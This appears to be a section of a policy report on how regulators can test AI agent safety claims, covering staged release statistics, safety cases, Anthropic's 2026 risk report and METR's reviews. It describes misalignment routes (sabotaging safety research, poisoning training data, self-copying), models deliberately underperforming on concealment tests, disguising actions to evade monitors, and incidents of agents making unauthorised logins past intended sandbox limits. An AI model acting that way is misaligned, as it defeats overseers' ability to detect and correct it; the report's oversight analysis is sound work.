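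Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the example claim is true, and a 10% chance that the model's failure rate is higher, possibly as high as 1 in 100. Strigini's calculation then gives a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per session. If the developer released the model to everyone at once, with ten million sessions a day, the regulator should expect up to about 10,000 unauthorised logins on the first day. Staged release could look like this:

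| Clean sessions so far | Highest justified risk estimate per session | Sessions allowed in the next stage | Expected failures in that stage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,500 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 1,100 | 1 in 22,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 11,100 | 1 in 74,000 | 100,000 | 1.4 |

Use can grow about tenfold at each stage while the expected number of failures stays at about one or fewer. A model at the limit would produce one failure on average in the last stage, so a single failure there should lead to an investigation but not automatically end the release. A failure in the first 1,100 sessions would be a much stronger reason to stop.

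These figures assume that the developer catches every failure. Even then, a developer that passed every stage would have a record of only 111,100 sessions, so it would need to record more to support the example claim by the ordinary test.

AI models are updated often, and a record without failures covers only one version. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of that record carries over to a new version, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a failure, an assessor who is certain the new version is no worse needs no more miles. One who is 99% confident needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million more.

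After 83,000 clean sessions with the old version, the same method requires about 24,000 new sessions for the example claim at 99% confidence and 219,000 at 80%. A developer who gave the update 1% of ten million daily sessions would collect 219,000 in a little over two days. A business that ran 1,000 sessions a day, using only its own record, would need seven months. Even a small fix can't be exempt because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software.

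Early records may not predict later failure rates, because the first customers may be unusually careful or may use the model for unusually simple work. The regulator could require the developer to choose early sessions at random from the work it expects, though new kinds of work will appear later. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more over a single model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

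As in tests, failures may come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that ignoring this possibility can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In the most extreme case, either every session fails or none does, so a model with a 1 in 100 chance of failing has a 99% chance of a clean record, however many sessions it runs. A less extreme case could occur if a model misbehaved only with one customer's software, and that customer joined in the last stage.

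To rule out a given failure rate, a developer needs a failure-free record about three times as long as the average wait for a failure at that rate. Waiting that long is acceptable when the failure is an unauthorised login that exposes a few messages, but not when it could kill thousands of people. For failures that grave, developers can watch for less serious warning signs instead.

Strigini's "backup claims" are more useful here. A backup claim is a weaker limit that the developer can justify even if the main claim is wrong. Suppose an independent access-control program stops all but 1 in 1,000 unauthorised logins, even when the model tries to get around it. If the risk that the model attempts such a login in its first session is also 1 in 1,000, the risk that it succeeds is about 1 in a million, even before there is any record of use without failures. If even that is too high for the potential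 harm, the developer should not give the model access to the system.

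## Combining the evidence into an argument that outsiders can test

A regulator who has test counts, red-team reports and usage records still has to decide what they show when taken together. A safety case sets out that reasoning by dividing a top claim into sub-claims and giving the evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

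Suppose the developer in the example claim has replayed 400,000 sessions of customers' work and found no unauthorised logins. With the example claim as the top claim, a short safety case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that would sink it |
|---|---|---|
| The test sessions represent customers' work | A random draw from the last three months | Customers will want similar work next quarter |
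| The model rarely fails in such sessions | No failures in 400,000 sessions | Failures don't come in clusters |
| The grader would have caught failures | It caught 59 of 59 staged logins | Real failures look like the staged ones |
| The model behaves the same way in use | No failures in a second run with its test awareness suppressed | The suppression worked |
| Customers get the version that was tested | A signed record of the model, instructions and permissions | Businesses don't loosen the permissions |

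An outsider who wants to test the case should start with the last column. The case holds if the grader catches at least 95% of failures, which puts the upper bound at about 0.8 failures per 100,000 sessions. But if agents misuse logins in ways that nobody staged, and the grader therefore catches only half of real failures, the bound rises to 1.5 and the case fails, even though every item in the evidence column is still accurate.

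Small doubts also add up. A regulator who is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims may be as little as 75% sure that all five are true, or 77% sure if the doubts are independent. To guarantee 95% overall, the regulator would need to be 99% sure of each. A false sub-claim leaves the top claim unsupported, though not necessarily false, and by Strigini's argument most of the risk may lie in those cases.

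### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's 186-page risk report covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Its chapter on misalignment argues that there is a low risk of the models acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. The chapter considers eight routes to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code for a later model to exploit, poisoning a later model's training data, or copying itself to outside computers.

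Anthropic argues separately that other routes add little risk (Claim 7) and that people are unlikely to plant misalignment on purpose (Claim 8). It sorts the remaining risk by whether the company has reason to think a form of misalignment exists. It then divides the unknown forms into pervasive ones, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent ones, which appear in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each group, the risk is

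chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The claims fill in most of these terms:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
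| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by the harm (Claim 4) | Included in the previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on the estimates. Many of these estimates depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company relies on.

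Claim 3 relies on it most directly. Part of the argument is that Anthropic saw no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models or in its assessment of the new ones. That is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden such misalignment. Claim 4 uses weaker versions of the same arguments, because testers are less likely to find a fault that appears only in narrow conditions.

For harm that Anthropic could still reverse, Claim 5 relies on four conditions: a model would have to try many times to do serious damage, many of its attempts would happen where the company monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and the company would then step in. If a model makes 20 attempts and each has a 15% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is 96%. If the model can disguise its actions and the chance per attempt falls to 1%, the chance of catching at least one falls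 to 18%.

Some of the support doesn't depend on Claim 1. Anthropic also argues from how it trained the models, and says under Claim 4 that to cause a catastrophe, a model would have to get many things right, which current models aren't capable enough to do.

Anthropic acknowledges this dependence in the report. The first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to its concession that many other claims would then fail. The evidence for Claim 1 is that models do badly on tests of their ability to reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave selectively. But a model that was good at concealment might deliberately do badly on these tests.

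Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents exposed a different gap, because nobody noticed them at the time even though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, when the earliest incident then known was about three months old. The fourth incident, from January, came to light in August while Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR.

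The incidents show that a model can do serious harm unnoticed without any covert capability. A company that has seen no misbehaviour therefore needs to show that someone was checking for it, as well as that the model couldn't have hidden it. The incidents don't refute Claim 5, which mainly concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models, not hacking tests.

Taken at face value, the claims imply a very low risk from the eight routes, but Anthropic rated the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had previously rated misalignment risk "very low" and cited the incidents as a reason for the change.

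thezvi agrees with the "low" rating but rejects Claim 7. A company's success against eight dangers it listed and prepared for is poor evidence about a ninth, just as a model's score on questions it trained on is poor evidence about new ones. He also objects that the chapter covers only deliberate harm, when much of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in was incidental to what the models were trying to do. An agent that borrows a login to finish a job faster isn't trying to cause a catastrophe. So even if all eight claims are true, they provide little support for the example claim.

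### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its support for their arguments has weakened, but its view of the risk has changed much less.

The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence rigorous enough to support the conclusion. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in writing. METR thought this unlikely, and did not expect it to create much risk in a model with such limited capabilities.

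In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record of public use was accurate but covered only part of what the model had done. Neither organisation knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had got into a real company's system during a test that January.

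In May, METR (2026) went further on a different risk, that AI models could automate research and development with catastrophic results. Anthropic had rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but METR did not think the company's report adequately supported that rating.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment chapter for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

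Anthropic and METR therefore agree on the rating but not on what justifies it. The difference matters because an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the company's safeguards stay the same. It also can't support the example claim, since any current agent can type a password.

The effect of redactions has changed too. In 2025, Anthropic cut little from the public version, and METR judged that only two cuts mattered to its assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4, and details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both supported Anthropic's case, and METR relied on redacted information to agree that the conclusion extended to Opus 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version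 of the Opus 4.6 report.

In October 2026, examples missing from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

METR had more access for its work on automated research, published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.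 That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

METR could at least disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A regulator should insist on both disclosures and ask the reviewer to state whether the missing material made the developer's case stronger or weaker. Where the law lets officials demand information, they can also read the unredacted originals.

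### Limits and proofs

Some evidence comes from limits on what the agent can access rather than from sampling the model. If an agent works on a computer with no connection to the payroll system, a developer can show that it won't log in there without running thousands of sessions. A developer could also have a separate program hold all the passwords and sign in on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never sees them.

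But someone has to check that the limits work. In Anthropic's four incidents, internet access was supposed to be blocked but wasn't. A simple program that tries to reach the internet at the start of each session, and ends the session if it succeeds, would probably have prevented the incidents.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small conventional program meets its specification on every possible input. Klein and colleagues did this in 2009 for seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access). Such a proof still depends on the hardware working and the specification being the right one.

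Developers can combine proofs with tests. Researchers showed in September 2026 that proving correct behavior in all but a fraction w of sessions cuts the number of tests needed by a factor of 1/w. Failures can then happen only in that fraction, so an overall failure limit of p allows a failure rate of p/w within it. The tester needs about 3w/p failure-free sessions from the unproved fraction, compared with 3/p from all sessions.

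Suppose a developer narrows the example claim to logins that succeed, and proves that its password program blocks every unapproved login to the services on a list. If 99% of sessions can reach only those services, w is 1%. The developer then needs 2,995 clean sessions from the remaining 1%, instead of the 299,572 that the original test required. It also has to know w accurately, because if 3% of sessions can actually reach other services, the same 2,995 sessions support only a weaker limit of 3 in 100,000.

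Formal proof seldom works for the model itself. It requires an exact definition of correct behaviour, and nobody has one for "do what the customer wants without overstepping". Even with a narrower definition, the proof would have to cover every open-ended request in the fraction of requests it applies to, and every response the model's billions of parameters could produce. Developers should therefore expect to prove properties of the software around a model, and to test the model itself.

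### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

A regulator also has to decide how strong the whole case must be. The usual 95% threshold is a convention that doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong decision. As with red-team campaigns, a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should approve a model only once the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. At those odds, approving and waiting have the same expected harm.

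Kaur applies this rule to a regulator trying to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, who initially thinks them equally likely. Each clean trial multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.999/0.9995. Reducing those odds to 1 in 100 takes about 9,204 clean trials, roughly three times the 2,995 in the ordinary test. After 2,995 clean trials, the regulator should still think the higher rate has about an 18% chance of being the true one.

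The same calculation for the example claim, with 1 in 200,000 as the lower rate, gives these numbers of clean sessions:

| Cost of an unsafe release, compared with a delay | Starting at even odds | Starting with a 10% chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 461,000 | 21,000 |
| 100 times | 921,000 | 482,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1.38 million | 942,000 |

The required number of sessions grows slowly as the stakes rise, so a regulator doesn't need a precise estimate of how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay. If the regulator starts at even odds that the model is unsafe, treating an unsafe release as 1,000 times as bad as a delay, instead of 100 times, lengthens the test by only half. If the rest of the safety case justifies lowering that initial chance from 50% to 10%, the test needs about 439,000 fewer sessions in both cases.

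However, that evidence has to bear on the same question. A red team has almost no chance of distinguishing a model that fails once in 100,000 sessions from one that fails once in 200,000. It may well catch a model that fails far more often, but counting failures can also rule out such a model in fairly few sessions. About 48,000 sessions without a failure are enough to tell a rate of 1 in 200,000 from 1 in 10,000, if the two rates start out equally likely and wrongly approving the worse model is 100 times as bad as wrongly rejecting the better one.

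Like the acceptable failure rate in Levy and Perl's proposal, the cost ratio is a value judgement that a public authority should make. A developer bears much of the loss from a delay but only part of the harm from an unsafe release, so it will tend to set the ratio too low. Regulators may set it too high, because the public can see the harm from a model they approved but not the benefits of one they held back.

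### The danger of one-sided reasoning

People who write a safety case know what conclusion they are supposed to reach, and may collect only the evidence that supports it. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes a case that went badly wrong in this way. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near hot pipes.

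Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The elaborate document they produced made the aircraft look better understood than it was. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had handed over its part with more than 40% of the hazards still open.

The risk report could have the same problem, since Anthropic wrote it about its own models and wants to keep using them. In several of the report's claims, Anthropic also treats the absence of visible trouble as evidence of safety, as the Nimrod team did. In its favour, the report states its limitations, and Anthropic raised the risk rating after the incidents.

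One remedy is to have an independent reviewer look for flaws in the case, which can work. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised it for approving work it had not checked properly. A reviewer needs enough time and access to find the flaws, and the freedom to publish them. For the October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a regulator shouldn't have to depend on a developer choosing not to use its veto.

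A regulator could also pay a second team to argue from the same evidence that the model is unsafe. For the example claim, that team would try to show that each assumption in the last column of the safety case is false. It might search customers' systems for kinds of stray password that the staged logins left out, or check how many businesses have loosened the agent's permissions.

Readers also often can't tell how thoroughly anyone has checked a case, a problem that graded assurance levels address. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. On such a scale, METR's October review, which METR calls relatively lightweight, would probably rank below its November work, although METR concluded in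 both that the risk was low.

An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditors investigated and how much they had to take on trust. Auditors with complete access could find a developer's argument poor, and their audit would still deserve the highest level. Companies might advertise a high level as a safety rating, so the auditor's conclusion should always appear beside it.
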